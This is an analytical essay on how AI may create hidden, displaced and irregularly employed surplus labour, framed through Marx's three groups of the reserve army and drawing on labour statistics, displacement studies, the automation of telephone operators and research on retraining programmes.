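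Marx accepted that machinery could increase employment in other industries. Using the 1861 census, he counted 94,145 people in England and Wales working in gas-works, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and the railways. Domestic servants numbered 1,208,648, slightly more than everyone employed in textile factories and mines combined. He argued that highly productive industry allowed the wealthy to keep more servants. His objection that displaced workers may not be the ones hired has held up better. Autor and Thompson agree with it, observing that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. They also note that living standards for the British working class took five decades to start rising after industrialisation began.

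Current evidence gives some support to both sides. SIEPR cites a study in which firms that adopted AI increased their employment by 10 per cent over the next two years, as one would expect if lower costs bring in more business. But growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, and their gains may come at the expense of rivals. In a US Census Bureau survey, only 5 per cent of firms reported any effect on employment, with gains and losses equally common. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and too few firms have adopted AI. Evidence on new kinds of work will take even longer, since statisticians recognise new occupations years after they appear.

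The payroll records allow a partial check for young people. In November 2022, the two most exposed fifths of occupations accounted for about 57 per cent of employed 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample. Their decline lowered the age group's employment by about 6 per cent, and growth in less exposed jobs offset about 4 points of that, leaving a net fall of 1.9 per cent. Employment in every older age group grew. Other work thus replaced most of the lost jobs in number, but the least exposed occupations are largely manual work, cleaning and health care, which many graduates who had hoped for an office career would consider a step down.

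## The latent group: people still in shrinking jobs or waiting outside the labour market

Many of the people AI affects do not appear in the unemployment figures, because they still have a job or have put off looking for another. They belong to Marx's latent group. His model was the English farm labourer, whose line of work was permanently shrinking but who stayed in the village until jobs opened up elsewhere.

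On this account, the line of work must be in lasting decline, it must have more people than it needs without the excess being counted as unemployed, and those people must be ready to take other work. A person can belong to the latent group without meeting all three conditions. For example, a mother who has never worked in an office may be waiting for a job to open up. The conditions still help to separate people whom AI could make surplus from people who are waiting for other reasons.

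| | Declining line of work | Hidden surplus | Ready to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff kept on although AI could do much of their work | In some occupations | Yes, but nobody has counted it | Often not, while their pay is good |
| Young people who study longer or live on family support | Yes, if they wanted exposed office jobs | Yes | Mostly |
| Carers and others outside the labour force who want a job | Seldom | Yes, though carers are not idle | About a quarter, on a strict count |
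| Outsourced office workers in India and the Philippines | Not by 2025 | Some, between projects | Yes, but borders limit where |

### Office staff whom employers keep for a time

No statistical agency counts employees whose jobs AI could largely do. The nearest figure comes from the International Labour Organization's 2025 index, which places 3.3 per cent of the world's jobs, most of them clerical, in its highest category of exposure to generative AI. Employers may still need many of the people in these jobs, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the surplus.

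American office work as a whole is not in decline either. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly report, *The Employment Situation* (2026), the information industry lost 33,000 jobs between August and October 2026 and financial activities lost 13,000, but professional and business services gained 108,000. Clerical jobs could still be shrinking within a growing industry, so these totals don't show whether any one occupation is in decline.

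Economists call it labour hoarding when an employer keeps people it does not currently need. Walter Oi gave the standard explanation in *Labor as a Quasi-Fixed Factor* (1962), which is that employers invest in recruiting and training workers and lose that investment when they dismiss them. Jon Fay and James Medoff measured the practice in *Labor and Output over the Business Cycle* (1985) by asking managers of American factories about their last slump. The typical plant had paid for about 8 per cent more blue-collar hours than production required. Workers spent roughly half of the extra time on other useful work, which left 4 per cent as hoarded labour.

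Those managers expected orders to recover. An employer who has just bought an AI system is waiting to find out whether it works. Suppose a clerk costs $50,000 a year and, now that the system does part of her job, her remaining work is worth $35,000 to the company. Keeping her through a year's trial costs $15,000. Dismissing her costs $15,000 in severance, whether the company does it now or after the trial. If it dismisses her now and the system then fails, it must also spend $20,000 on finding and training a replacement. The expected costs are:

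- dismiss now: $15,000 + (chance of failure × $20,000)
- wait a year: $15,000 + (chance of success × $15,000)

Waiting is cheaper if the chance of failure is above about 43 per cent, so a company that estimates it at 50 per cent keeps the clerk, while one that estimates it at 20 per cent dismisses her. If employment law required severance of $40,000, the company would wait whenever the chance of failure was above 25 per cent. Normal turnover also favours waiting, because the company pays no severance to a clerk who resigns.

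Public employers can wait longer still, because they have no profits to protect and their staff often have strong protection against dismissal. But a political decision can release many people at once. According to BLS's January issue of *The Employment Situation* (2026), US federal employment fell by 327,000, or 10.9 per cent, between October 2024 and January 2026, partly because employees who had accepted a deferred resignation offer left the payroll. This reflected a policy of shrinking the government, and AI need not have replaced anyone.

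Private employers usually cut shrinking jobs during recessions. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all job losses in American routine occupations, including much clerical work, had occurred in and around recessions since the 1980s. In Marx's account, it became clear how many village labourers were surplus when a boom elsewhere drew them away, whereas surplus office staff are more likely to become apparent in a slump.

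The difference is mostly pay. Marx's farm labourers earned the lowest wages in the country, so almost any job in a town was an improvement. A clerk on $50,000 has a high reservation wage (the lowest wage at which she will take a job), and she would probably lose money by moving. She is therefore not much of a reserve for other employers, even though her own no longer needs her.

### Young people who put off looking

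Graduates who stay at university because offices have cut entry-level hiring fit Marx's conditions better than anyone else. The work they trained for is shrinking, at least at entry level, unemployment figures exclude them, and most would take a suitable job immediately. Their number is also very hard to estimate.

Official figures show that 959,000 people aged 16 to 24 in the UK were not in education, employment or training (NEET) in July to September 2026, or 12.7 per cent of the age group, according to EconoTimes' *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record* (2026). That was 22,000 fewer than in the previous quarter but 17,000 more than a year earlier. More than half of NEETs are neither looking for work nor available for it, according to Elizabeth Gerard of the Learning and Work Institute, quoted in Xinhua's *Nearly 1 mln young Britons not in education, employment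 or training* (2026). The others are mostly job-seekers, who belong to the floating group.

The NEET figure leaves out anyone who prolongs their studies, and it includes young people who are too ill to work. AI is also not the obvious cause of the increase. A policy manager at the British Chambers of Commerce, quoted by Xinhua, blames rising costs for employers. In low-income countries, where far fewer young people compete for office jobs, the NEET rate is 27.9 per cent, according to Global Issues' *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (2026). The International Labour Organization, whose report that article summarises, warns that AI could make it harder for educated young people in rich countries to find work and calls for close monitoring, but its warning includes no estimate of how many people are waiting now.

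American figures come closer to counting people who are waiting for work, because the household survey records whether people outside the labour force want a job. In October 2026, 1.62 million people aged 16 to 24 outside the labour force wanted one, according to BLS's *People not in the labor force by desire and availability for work*. The annual averages were 1.64 million in 2023 and 1.70 million in 2024, according to BLS's *Persons not in the labor force by desire and availability for work*. One month is not strictly comparable with a yearly average, but there is no sign that the number of young people waiting for work is growing. However, the survey misses some of the people most likely to be waiting because of AI, such as a graduate who has enrolled for a master's degree and would answer that she does not want a job until she finishes.

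### People outside the labour force who want a job

In October 2026, 6.0 million Americans wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, compared with 7.1 million who were, by BLS's seasonally adjusted figures. Economists disagree about whether they are a real reserve. Carl Weinberg of the research company High Frequency Economics, quoted by Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, thinks the country is at or near full employment and that "few idle folks are available". Demos' *Who Unemployment Rate Leaves Out* argues for publishing the number who want a job alongside the unemployment rate, because it reveals an unmet demand for work. Its example is a parent who leaves a job because child care costs too much.

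The detailed figures for October, which BLS does not adjust for the season, give some support to both views:

| People outside the labour force who want a job | Number |
|---|---|
| Had not looked for work in the past year | 3,544,000 |
| Had looked in the past year but could not start now | 555,000 |
| Had looked in the past year and could start now | 1,610,000 |
| Total (rounded) | 5,709,000 |

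Only 28 per cent had both looked in the past year and been free to start. Of these 1.6 million people, 451,000 had stopped looking because they thought their prospects were poor, 210,000 gave family responsibilities as the reason and 180,000 were in school or training. The number of carers must be higher than 210,000, since the table gives no reasons for the 3.5 million who had not looked in the past year. *Family Care, Health Issues Remain Top Workforce Barriers* (Hernández Kent, 2025) found that family responsibilities and health were the main reasons American adults gave for being unable to join the workforce in 2024.

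Most of these people would therefore need more than a vacancy, such as a nursery place or better health. They also do not meet the condition of a declining line of work, because caring and illness keep people out of growing occupations as well as shrinking ones. If AI were pushing many people into this group, the total should be rising quickly. The October figure is only 2 per cent above the 2024 average of 5.59 million, and part of the increase may come from the new population estimates that BLS adopts each year.

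Rainey reports that the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026 as the labour force shrank by about 178,000. The household survey is too small to measure such a change reliably, so the fall may not reflect a movement into the latent group. BLS treats a monthly change in the survey's employment figure of less than about 650,000 as statistically insignificant, and the labour force had apparently grown by 421,000 the month before.

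People leave the latent group in large numbers. About 2.3 million of the Americans unemployed in October were returning to the labour force, and another 0.8 million were looking for a first job. Together they made up 43 per cent of the unemployed and were almost as numerous as the 3.2 million who had lost a job or finished a temporary one.

### Women's unpaid work as a latent reserve

Marx noticed that employers used machinery to replace men with women, but he did not ask what the women had been doing before. Marxist feminists took up this question in the 1970s. Veronica Beechey, a British sociologist, argued in *Some Notes on Female Wage Labour in Capitalist Production* (1977) that married women were an especially convenient part of the reserve army. A husband's wage covered part of their living costs, so employers could pay them less than a worker needs to live on. When employers dismissed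 them, they could go back to unpaid work at home, and many never registered as unemployed. On this view the household, like the village in Marx's account, supports people at no cost to employers until they are needed. The usual example is the Second World War, when women filled jobs in munitions factories and many lost them once the men returned.

The evidence is mixed on whether women lose their jobs first in a slump, as they should if they are a reserve that employers call up and send home. Ruth Milkman's *Women's Work and Economic Crisis* (1976) found that the division between men's and women's jobs partly protected American women in the Depression of the 1930s. Heavy industry, which employed men, collapsed, while clerical and service work held up better, and employers seldom gave women's jobs to men. Irene Bruegel's *Women as a Reserve Army of Labour* (1979) found that British women in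 manufacturing, particularly part-timers, were more likely than men to lose their jobs in the 1970s, but that the growth of services kept women's total employment up. Beechey's argument also has an internal difficulty, because an employer who can pay women less has a reason to dismiss the men first.

Another objection is that mothers caring for small children may not be "surplus" labour. A redundant farm labourer could leave the village without reducing the harvest, but if a mother of small children takes a job, someone else has to look after them. Her unpaid work at home is necessary, so she counts as hidden surplus only if other care is available.

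The reserve has also shrunk. Women now hold 50.1 per cent of American payroll jobs outside farming. In 2024, 74 per cent of mothers with children under 18 were in the labour force, compared with 94 per cent of fathers, according to BLS's *Employment status of the population by sex, marital status*. About 8.9 million mothers were outside it, and many did not want a job. Among all American women outside the labour force in October 2026, 4.9 per cent wanted a job, compared with 6.2 per cent of the men. Beechey's case is stronger in countries where few women have paid work. Global Issues reports that women worldwide are still about 24 per cent less likely than men to be in the labour force.

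AI could revive part of Beechey's argument in rich countries, because the clerical jobs that sheltered women in the 1930s are now among the most exposed to it. In high-income countries, 9.6 per cent of women's jobs are in the highest category of exposure on the International Labour Organization's index, against 3.5 per cent of men's. A displaced secretary who can live on her husband's salary may stop looking for work after a few months, and she would then no longer be counted as unemployed, as Beechey described. The same is true of a displaced man with a well-paid wife, so the effect now depends on having a partner's income to live on.

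### Outsourced office work in India and the Philippines

Companies in rich countries also send office work abroad. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, put the industry's workforce at about 5.8 million in 2025. Its Philippine counterpart, IBPAP, counted about 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced services at the end of 2024 and expected 1.9 million a year later. On those figures both industries were still growing, so neither yet qualified as a declining line of work, however exposed its tasks were to AI.

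There were some signs of surplus labour inside Indian software companies, which keep a "bench" of salaried staff waiting for their next project, a form of labour hoarding. In June 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, one of the largest, limited time on the bench to 35 days a year. A month later it announced about 12,000 job cuts, roughly 2 per cent of its workforce. Its chief executive attributed the cuts to mismatched skills and denied that AI was the reason.

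Outsourcing also makes it cheaper for firms to stop delaying job cuts. An American insurer that uses a supplier in Manila to handle claims can buy an AI system and let the supplier's contract lapse. The insurer pays no severance, and American statistics show no job loss. The supplier has to find other clients for its staff or dismiss them.

Those workers may be ready to move, but the jobs they could take are often in another country. English farm labourers could walk to a town, while a Filipino claims handler needs a visa to work for the insurer in Ohio. Competition for other jobs at home can be severe. Worldwide, 402 million people wanted work but had none in 2024, including the officially unemployed, according to UN Geneva's *Economic recovery losing steam warns UN labour agency* (2025), and People Matters gives a forecast of 408 million for 2026. Many graduates in both countries went into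 outsourcing because there were too few other good jobs. If AI stops these companies recruiting, it will probably first affect the next graduates, who will have to wait at home or take worse jobs.

### How long the group can last

Marx's rural reserve lasted because births in the villages kept replacing the people who left. His passage on the latent group does not mention births, but the census he used implies them, because the country parishes kept growing even as many people moved to the towns. An office occupation can replace its leavers only by recruiting, so once employers stop, it shrinks as staff quit, retire or lose their jobs.

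Suppose an occupation has 100,000 people, employers stop hiring and 15 per cent of the remaining workers leave each year. Without any dismissals, about 44,000 remain after five years and 20,000 after ten. If all of them count as latent while they stay, this part of the group halves about every four years and three months.

As some declining occupations run down, others could begin to decline and take their place. If AI put another occupation of 100,000 people into decline every year, and 15 per cent of the remaining staff in each left annually, the number of people still in declining jobs would level off at about 667,000. The number would hold only as long as AI kept reaching new occupations, and a recession could put many of these people out of work within months.

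The supply of young people is closer to that from Marx's villages, because schools and universities produce a new cohort every year. If 100,000 graduates a year each waited two years before looking for work, there would always be 200,000 waiting. Family money and student loans limit how long each can wait, but the group would last as long as offices recruited too few beginners. New parents and people with ageing relatives also replace those whose caring duties end, and would do so without AI.

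The latent group will therefore probably outlast the retained office staff in it, and its members will have less and less office experience. Merivale, the Oxford economist whom Marx quotes on emigration, warned that replacing lost adult workers takes a generation. Training a claims specialist takes less time, but an insurer that wanted twenty in a sudden boom would not find them among graduates who had never been hired.

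## The floating group: laid-off workers looking for another regular job

A claims clerk who loses her job and applies for others joins the floating group. She leaves the reserve army if she finds another regular job, even a worse one, a move known as occupational downgrading. She may instead turn to irregular work, which would put her in the stagnant group, or stop looking altogether.

The outcome depends partly on how long a laid-off worker can afford to search. Suppose she earned $50,000 and a hotel offers her $38,000 in her second month out of work. While she has savings and unemployment insurance, she can refuse and wait for something better. By the ninth month her insurance has probably run out, and she may accept the same offer because her reservation wage, the lowest pay she will take, has fallen. If no offer comes, she must decide whether to keep searching. In *Too fast to adjust*,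 Levy Yeyati (2026) models this as a choice in which people leave the labour force once an alternative, such as early retirement or a disability benefit, is worth more to them than continuing to search.

### Where displaced Americans were in January 2026

Every two years BLS surveys Americans who have lost jobs. According to its *Worker Displacement* (2026), 3.3 million people lost a job they had held for three years or more between January 2023 and December 2025, 746,000 more than in 2021–23. In January 2026, 66.1 per cent of them had work again, 18.3 per cent were unemployed and 15.7 per cent were outside the labour force. Only the unemployed, some 607,000 people, belong to Marx's floating group.

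BLS counts people as displaced if their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. It does not ask about AI. Abolished positions, which accounted for 44.4 per cent of the losses, are the closest match to replacement by software, but companies also abolish positions after mergers and budget cuts. The survey leaves out the self-employed and anyone who never got a first job, so it misses the young people whom offices have stopped hiring, the group most affected in the American payroll records.

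| Occupation of lost job | People displaced | Working again | Unemployed | Outside the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 316,000 | 63.9% | 29.5% | 6.7% |
| Management, business and finance | 916,000 | 65.4% | 20.9% | 13.7% |
| Professional | 629,000 | 65.1% | 20.4% | 14.5% |
| Sales | 211,000 | 77.3% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| Service | 302,000 | 65.2% | 14.0% | 20.8% |
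| Production and transport | 565,000 | 65.3% | 12.9% | 21.9% |

Apart from sales staff, people from all these occupations were about equally likely to have found work. But among those who had not, 81 per cent of the former office staff were still looking, compared with 37 per cent of the former production and transport workers. A displaced clerk is thus more likely than a displaced machinist to remain in the floating group.

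Two years earlier, 17.0 per cent of displaced office staff were unemployed, according to BLS's *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job* (2024). The rise to 29.5 per cent may not be due to AI, since the number of office staff displaced fell slightly, from 330,000 to 316,000. Most of the rise also matches a fall in the share outside the labour force, from 14.6 to 6.7 per cent, while the share working again fell by only 4.5 points. The sample is also small. Levy Yeyati found 1,425 displaced workers aged 20 to 67 in the January 2024 survey, when BLS estimated the national total at 6.3 million. At that rate, the 2026 figures for office staff come from about 70 people, and a change of about 11 points could easily arise by chance.

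The number of managers and professionals who lost long-held jobs rose more clearly, from about 1.1 million to 1.5 million. This rise accounts for 60 per cent of the total increase in displacement. AI may have contributed, but over-hiring during the pandemic years may have too.

Age affects displaced workers' chances of finding work more than occupation does. Of those aged 25 to 54, 72.9 per cent were working again, compared with 57.3 per cent of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Nearly half of the oldest group had left the labour force, many presumably to retire.

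Many of those who found work took a pay cut. About 1.9 million people who had lost a full-time job were working again, 82 per cent of them as full-time employees, 10 per cent part-time and 8 per cent for themselves or unpaid in a family business. Among the full-time employees who reported their old pay, 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 per cent in the previous survey, and 27 per cent earned at least a fifth less. BLS mentions no adjustment for inflation, so part of the decline may reflect unusually fast pay growth in 2021–23, which would have lifted many people above their old salary in dollars. Even so, about half of these full-time employees had experienced occupational downgrading.

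### Telling a fast-moving pool from a stuck one

The survey gives the size of the floating group on one date but not how quickly people leave it. On average, about 92,000 people a month lost long-held jobs over the three years, and 607,000 were unemployed at the end. Dividing one by the other gives an average of 6.6 months' unemployment each. Very different experiences could produce that average:

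| | Everyone needs about as long | A minority gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a job | 6.6 months for all | 2 months for 87%; no job within three years for 13% |
| Unemployed in January 2026 | 607,000 | 607,000 |
| Of these, out of work for over a year | None | About 300,000 |

If everyone laid off takes about the same time to find a job, the group would nearly disappear within a year of the layoffs stopping. If a minority takes much longer, about 447,000 people would still be unemployed then. They are 13 per cent of those laid off but nearly three-quarters of those unemployed on the survey date, because people who find jobs quickly have already left the group.

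Figures on how long people have been unemployed would distinguish the two cases. BLS asks displaced workers how long they went without work but does not include the answers in its release. Levy Yeyati quotes the economist Robert Valletta's 2007–11 figures for Americans who were eligible for unemployment insurance and had been out of work for at least 26 weeks. Each month, 7.8 per cent of them found a job and 9.3 per cent left the labour force. At those rates, more than half would stop looking before they found a job. The period includes the worst recession since the 1930s, so the odds are probably better now. Many who stop looking later start again, and Levy Yeyati assumes that only a quarter leave for good.

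Ten more weeks of unemployment insurance reduced the monthly rate of leaving the labour force by about half a percentage point. A similar study found little effect on the rate at which people got jobs. Longer benefits can therefore make the floating group larger simply because fewer people stop looking for work.

### What job loss costs over the following years

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) is the starting point for most research on what happens after a layoff. The economists used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow people with at least six years' service who left firms that were cutting staff in the early 1980s, and compared them with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they left, and six years afterwards were still about 25 per cent below what they would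 otherwise have been. Losses were large even for people who found jobs in similar firms, which suggests that they had lost something tied to their old employer, such as seniority or knowledge of how that firm worked.

Later researchers found smaller but lasting losses. Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek (2010) repeated the study in Connecticut in a stronger economy. Earnings fell by about a third at first and were still 12 to 15 per cent down after six years. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that men who lost jobs in mass layoffs gave up the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the rest of their careers if unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8 per cent.

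In *Persistent Effects of Job Displacement* (1997), Ann Huff Stevens found that workers' earnings were still about 9 per cent below their expected level six or more years after a first displacement. She traced much of the lasting loss to further job losses in those years. The newest hires are often laid off first, so one layoff makes another more likely. Some people therefore enter the floating group several times, and a survey taken on any one date may count them as employed.

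*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a study of workers displaced by technology by Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels. They followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. They counted workers as displaced by technology if they lost a job in one of the occupations where technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980. These workers took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their real earnings fell by over 3 per cent more when they found it. Over ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. About half of the ten-year shortfall was thus common to displaced workers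 generally, and the rest was specific to those who lost jobs in declining occupations.

Mei and Rindels attribute the extra loss mainly to occupational downgrading. Workers whose skills have lost their market value tend to move to more routine work that involves less analysis and dealing with people. When the layoff came in a recession, the gap between these workers and other displaced workers widened by about three weeks of unemployment and five percentage points in the risk of becoming unemployed again.

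The Goldman figures look much milder than the 25 per cent loss in Pennsylvania, but they include people with short service as well as long, and they measure earnings growth rather than the level of earnings. The method also counts a clerk as displaced by technology if her firm went bankrupt for some other reason while clerical work was shrinking. Including such people probably makes the measured effect of technology too small.

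Young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others displaced by technology, because they changed occupations more readily and often moved to more analytical work. Mei and Rindels conclude that fears for new graduates may be exaggerated. But their evidence comes from people who had already had jobs, and a graduate who can't get hired for office work has less experience to draw on. Workers displaced by earlier software could also move to analytical work, but AI is now good at much of it.

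### The telephone operators

The best-documented case of a machine replacing an office-like job on a large scale is the American telephone exchange. In 1920 operators still connected most local calls by plugging wires into a board. Almost all were women, most of them young, and they made up about 2 per cent of the female workforce. AT&T had just begun replacing operators with mechanical switches, which let subscribers dial numbers themselves. By 1940, dial telephones made up 60 per cent of the telephones in its system.

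Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could measure the effects of automating telephone exchanges unusually well because each smaller city generally changed over all at once, in a few minutes. They compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that had changed over by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. After the change, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

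Feigenbaum and Gross traced women who were already operators from one census to the next to find out what happened to them. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They followed about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, in cities with and without dial telephones.

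Women whose exchange switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. Dial replaced most of the work, but the effect was limited because most operators would have left within the decade anyway. Turnover was as high as 40 per cent a year, and many women stopped work when they married. Operators aged 26 or over, who were more likely to have made a career of the job, suffered most. They were 7 points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for more than half of the operator jobs this age group lost. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

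Operators who stayed in work were about 10 percentage points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation than they would otherwise have been, and typical pay in their occupations was about 5 per cent lower. Few found other work with the telephone company or on private switchboards. A US Women's Bureau survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities gives some idea of the first year. In 1933 the bureau reported that 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, mainly in shops, offices and private exchanges. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

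Women who came of working age after the change did much better. The share of all young women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed. The estimate is a rise of 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8, so a fall equal to the whole loss of operator jobs is unlikely but not impossible. Among young women in work, the changes were:

| Occupation | Change in share of working women aged 16 to 25 |
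|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 points |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |

The four increases add up almost exactly to the operators' loss. Women in their early twenties tended to move into secretarial work, which paid about as well as the switchboard, while teenagers more often became waitresses. Most of the extra secretaries worked in industries that had not employed any locally before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for women the telephone company no longer hired. They found no general fall in young women's wages, though their data could not rule out a change of 10 per cent either way. But in the cities the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after automation.

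For the floating group, this history is fairly encouraging. The women who lost their jobs suffered lasting harm, but later generations found other work rather than joining a growing pool of job-seekers. The telephone company kept experienced operators for long-distance and emergency calls and recruited fewer beginners, much as offices appear to be doing now. The share of operators aged 16 to 25 fell from 68.5 per cent in 1920 to 27.8 per cent in 1940.

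The comparison with AI is weakest on the question of what other jobs were available. Dial telephones replaced operators but not typists, so a girl who would have worked at a switchboard could become a typist instead. A language model can answer customers, write letters and keep records, so it may reduce hiring in several of the alternatives at once. On the other hand, Feigenbaum and Gross point out that operators lost their work more abruptly than most people in occupations exposed to AI are likely to.

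### How much retraining helps

Retraining could shorten a displaced worker's search or lead to a better job. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* concludes that government programmes roughly break even. The review covers 56 randomised studies, according to the newsletter Workshift. A few "sector programmes", which train people for a particular industry in partnership with its employers, raise earnings several times more, but attempts to copy them have often failed. The review also concludes that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

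The best sector programmes have raised earnings substantially. Year Up gives low-income people aged 18 to 24 a year of full-time training, mainly for jobs in information technology and finance. In a randomised trial with 2,544 participants, it raised earnings by $8,251, or 30 per cent, in the seventh year, according to Social Programs That Work, a website that reviews such trials. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial* reports that Project QUEST raised the earnings of low-income adults in San Antonio by 20 per cent in the ninth year and 15 per cent in the eleventh.

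Neither programme was designed for experienced office workers. Training helps a 20-year-old start a career, but a claims clerk of 50 has to give up the one she already has. Year Up's graduates also took jobs in the kinds of office where AI is now reducing the hiring of young people, so later graduates may not do as well.

Evidence on people who have worked in AI-exposed occupations is less rigorous but more relevant. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who took federally funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only job-search help. For those from highly exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because they moved into less exposed work. Some of the gain may not be due to the training, since people who choose to train may be more determined.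 In Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, co-author Karen Ni notes that most trainees had low incomes, averaging $40,000 a year, and cautions against applying the results to everyone.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) reports worse results for the same federal programme. It uses over 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and finds that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field. Both findings can be right, because training may pay well for the minority who change occupation. The two studies also measure different things. Hyman and colleagues measure exposure to AI, while the 2026 study measures how routine the work is, which is a better guide to what older software could replace.

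The number of training places is a more basic limit. Levy Yeyati reports that the federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. About 7.4 million people lost jobs in 2023–25, counting everyone regardless of how long they had held the job. That is about 2.5 million a year, so the programme trained roughly one in 67 of them. An older American scheme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade also failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

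Levy Yeyati's model shows what happens when displaced workers have to queue. He assumes that someone with immediate access to training needs about nine and a half months to finish and find work, and that the whole system can return at most a fixed number of people to work each year. If that limit is Z and the number in the queue is U, then:

- people returning to work each year = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))

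With Z at 2.6 per cent of the workforce, as in his main scenario, the formula gives these results:

| People in the queue, as a share of the workforce | Returning to work each year | Average time in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost none | 9.5 months |
| 2.1% | 1.7% | 15 months |
| 4.2% | 2.3% | 22 months |

Doubling the queue raises the number of people who get through it by only about a third, and everybody waits longer. The same number of layoffs therefore does more harm if they come quickly. When Levy Yeyati shortens the main period of AI adoption from 14.6 years to 4.4, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently rises from 8 to 26 per cent. These percentages are not forecasts, because he assumes that AI will eventually take over 35 per cent of work and he chose the limit on capacity rather than measuring it. The mechanism is plausible for formal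 training, but most displaced people find work without such training, and employers can expand faster than colleges.

### What would keep the group large

The floating group would not stay large for long after a single wave of layoffs unless many people remained unemployed, but continuing layoffs would keep it large. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that AI could displace 6 to 7 per cent of American workers over a decade. With 160 million people in work, the middle of that range is about 10.4 million people, or 87,000 a month. If each searches for eight months, the floating group would gain about 700,000 people, a tenth of the 7.1 million Americans who were unemployed in October 2026. If the same layoffs came within three years, it would gain about 2.3 million, and more if competition for jobs made searches longer.

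Job searches can also get longer without layoffs if companies fill vacancies with AI. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70 per cent of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, and most of the people dismissed found work again. When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points because AI filled jobs that people would otherwise have got. Unemployment rose less with cheaper AI because firms used the savings to expand. The result depends on treating AI as an applicant that fills a vacancy, whereas a real company can install software without advertising a post. But it shows how the floating group could grow without layoffs.

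The group could also last because AI takes over the jobs that displaced people move into. Suppose Goldman's 10.4 million people all find new jobs after eight months, but AI later replaces them there too. If each new job lasts ten years, they spend about 6 per cent of their time searching, and some 650,000 of them are in the floating group at any moment. If each job lasts three years, they spend 18 per cent of their time searching, and the group grows to 1.9 million. It would stay that size even if no other workers lost their jobs.

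How long the new jobs last therefore matters as much as how many there are. Secretarial work employed women for decades after switchboard jobs disappeared. The Goldman evidence is less reassuring, because people who move down into more routine work may be taking the jobs that software will be able to do next. New firms could provide jobs that last longer, though *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses from AI come before job creation. In its figures for American firms founded between 1978 and 1993, each year's group of firms kept about 80 per cent of its initial employment through its first five years. If firms founded now do as well, most people they hire will not soon be looking for work again, but those firms may employ far fewer people to begin with.

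## The stagnant group: irregular and piece-rate work

A laid-off office worker whose savings run out before she finds a regular job may take work by the hour or by the piece. If that work is irregular and badly paid, she has moved from the floating group to the stagnant group, though an official survey will probably record her as self-employed. In Marx's account, members of the stagnant group also work the longest hours and come largely from declining trades.

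### How home piecework kept a reserve waiting

Marx traces the position of the 1860s homeworker to the piece rate. An employer who pays by the hour has to watch how hard people work, but one who pays by the piece can inspect the finished shirt and refuse a bad one, so he can send the work to homes he never visits.

An owner who pays by the piece also stops paying for idle time. Suppose a warehouse needs 1,000 shirts a week in the busy season and 200 in the slack season, and a woman can sew 20 a week. On weekly wages, the owner needs 50 women for the busy season, and in the slack season he must either dismiss 40 of them or pay them to sit idle. On piece rates, he pays for 200 shirts in a slack week whether he employs 10 women or 100. He may as well keep 100, who can make 2,000 shirts in a busy week and average two each in a slack one. Marx cites an 1865 account of Brussels printing workshops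 that took on more people than they needed, for orders that might never arrive, because the workers bore the loss.

Railways made orders harder to predict. Buyers who had once bought from warehouse stock now came to the City of London every fortnight and placed small orders for immediate delivery. Lace finishers around Nottingham, who usually worked from eight in the morning until eight at night, might start at six and stop at midnight when business was brisk. A factory owner lost money when his machinery stood idle, whereas the homeworker's employer, in Marx's words, risked nothing but "the skin of the worker himself".

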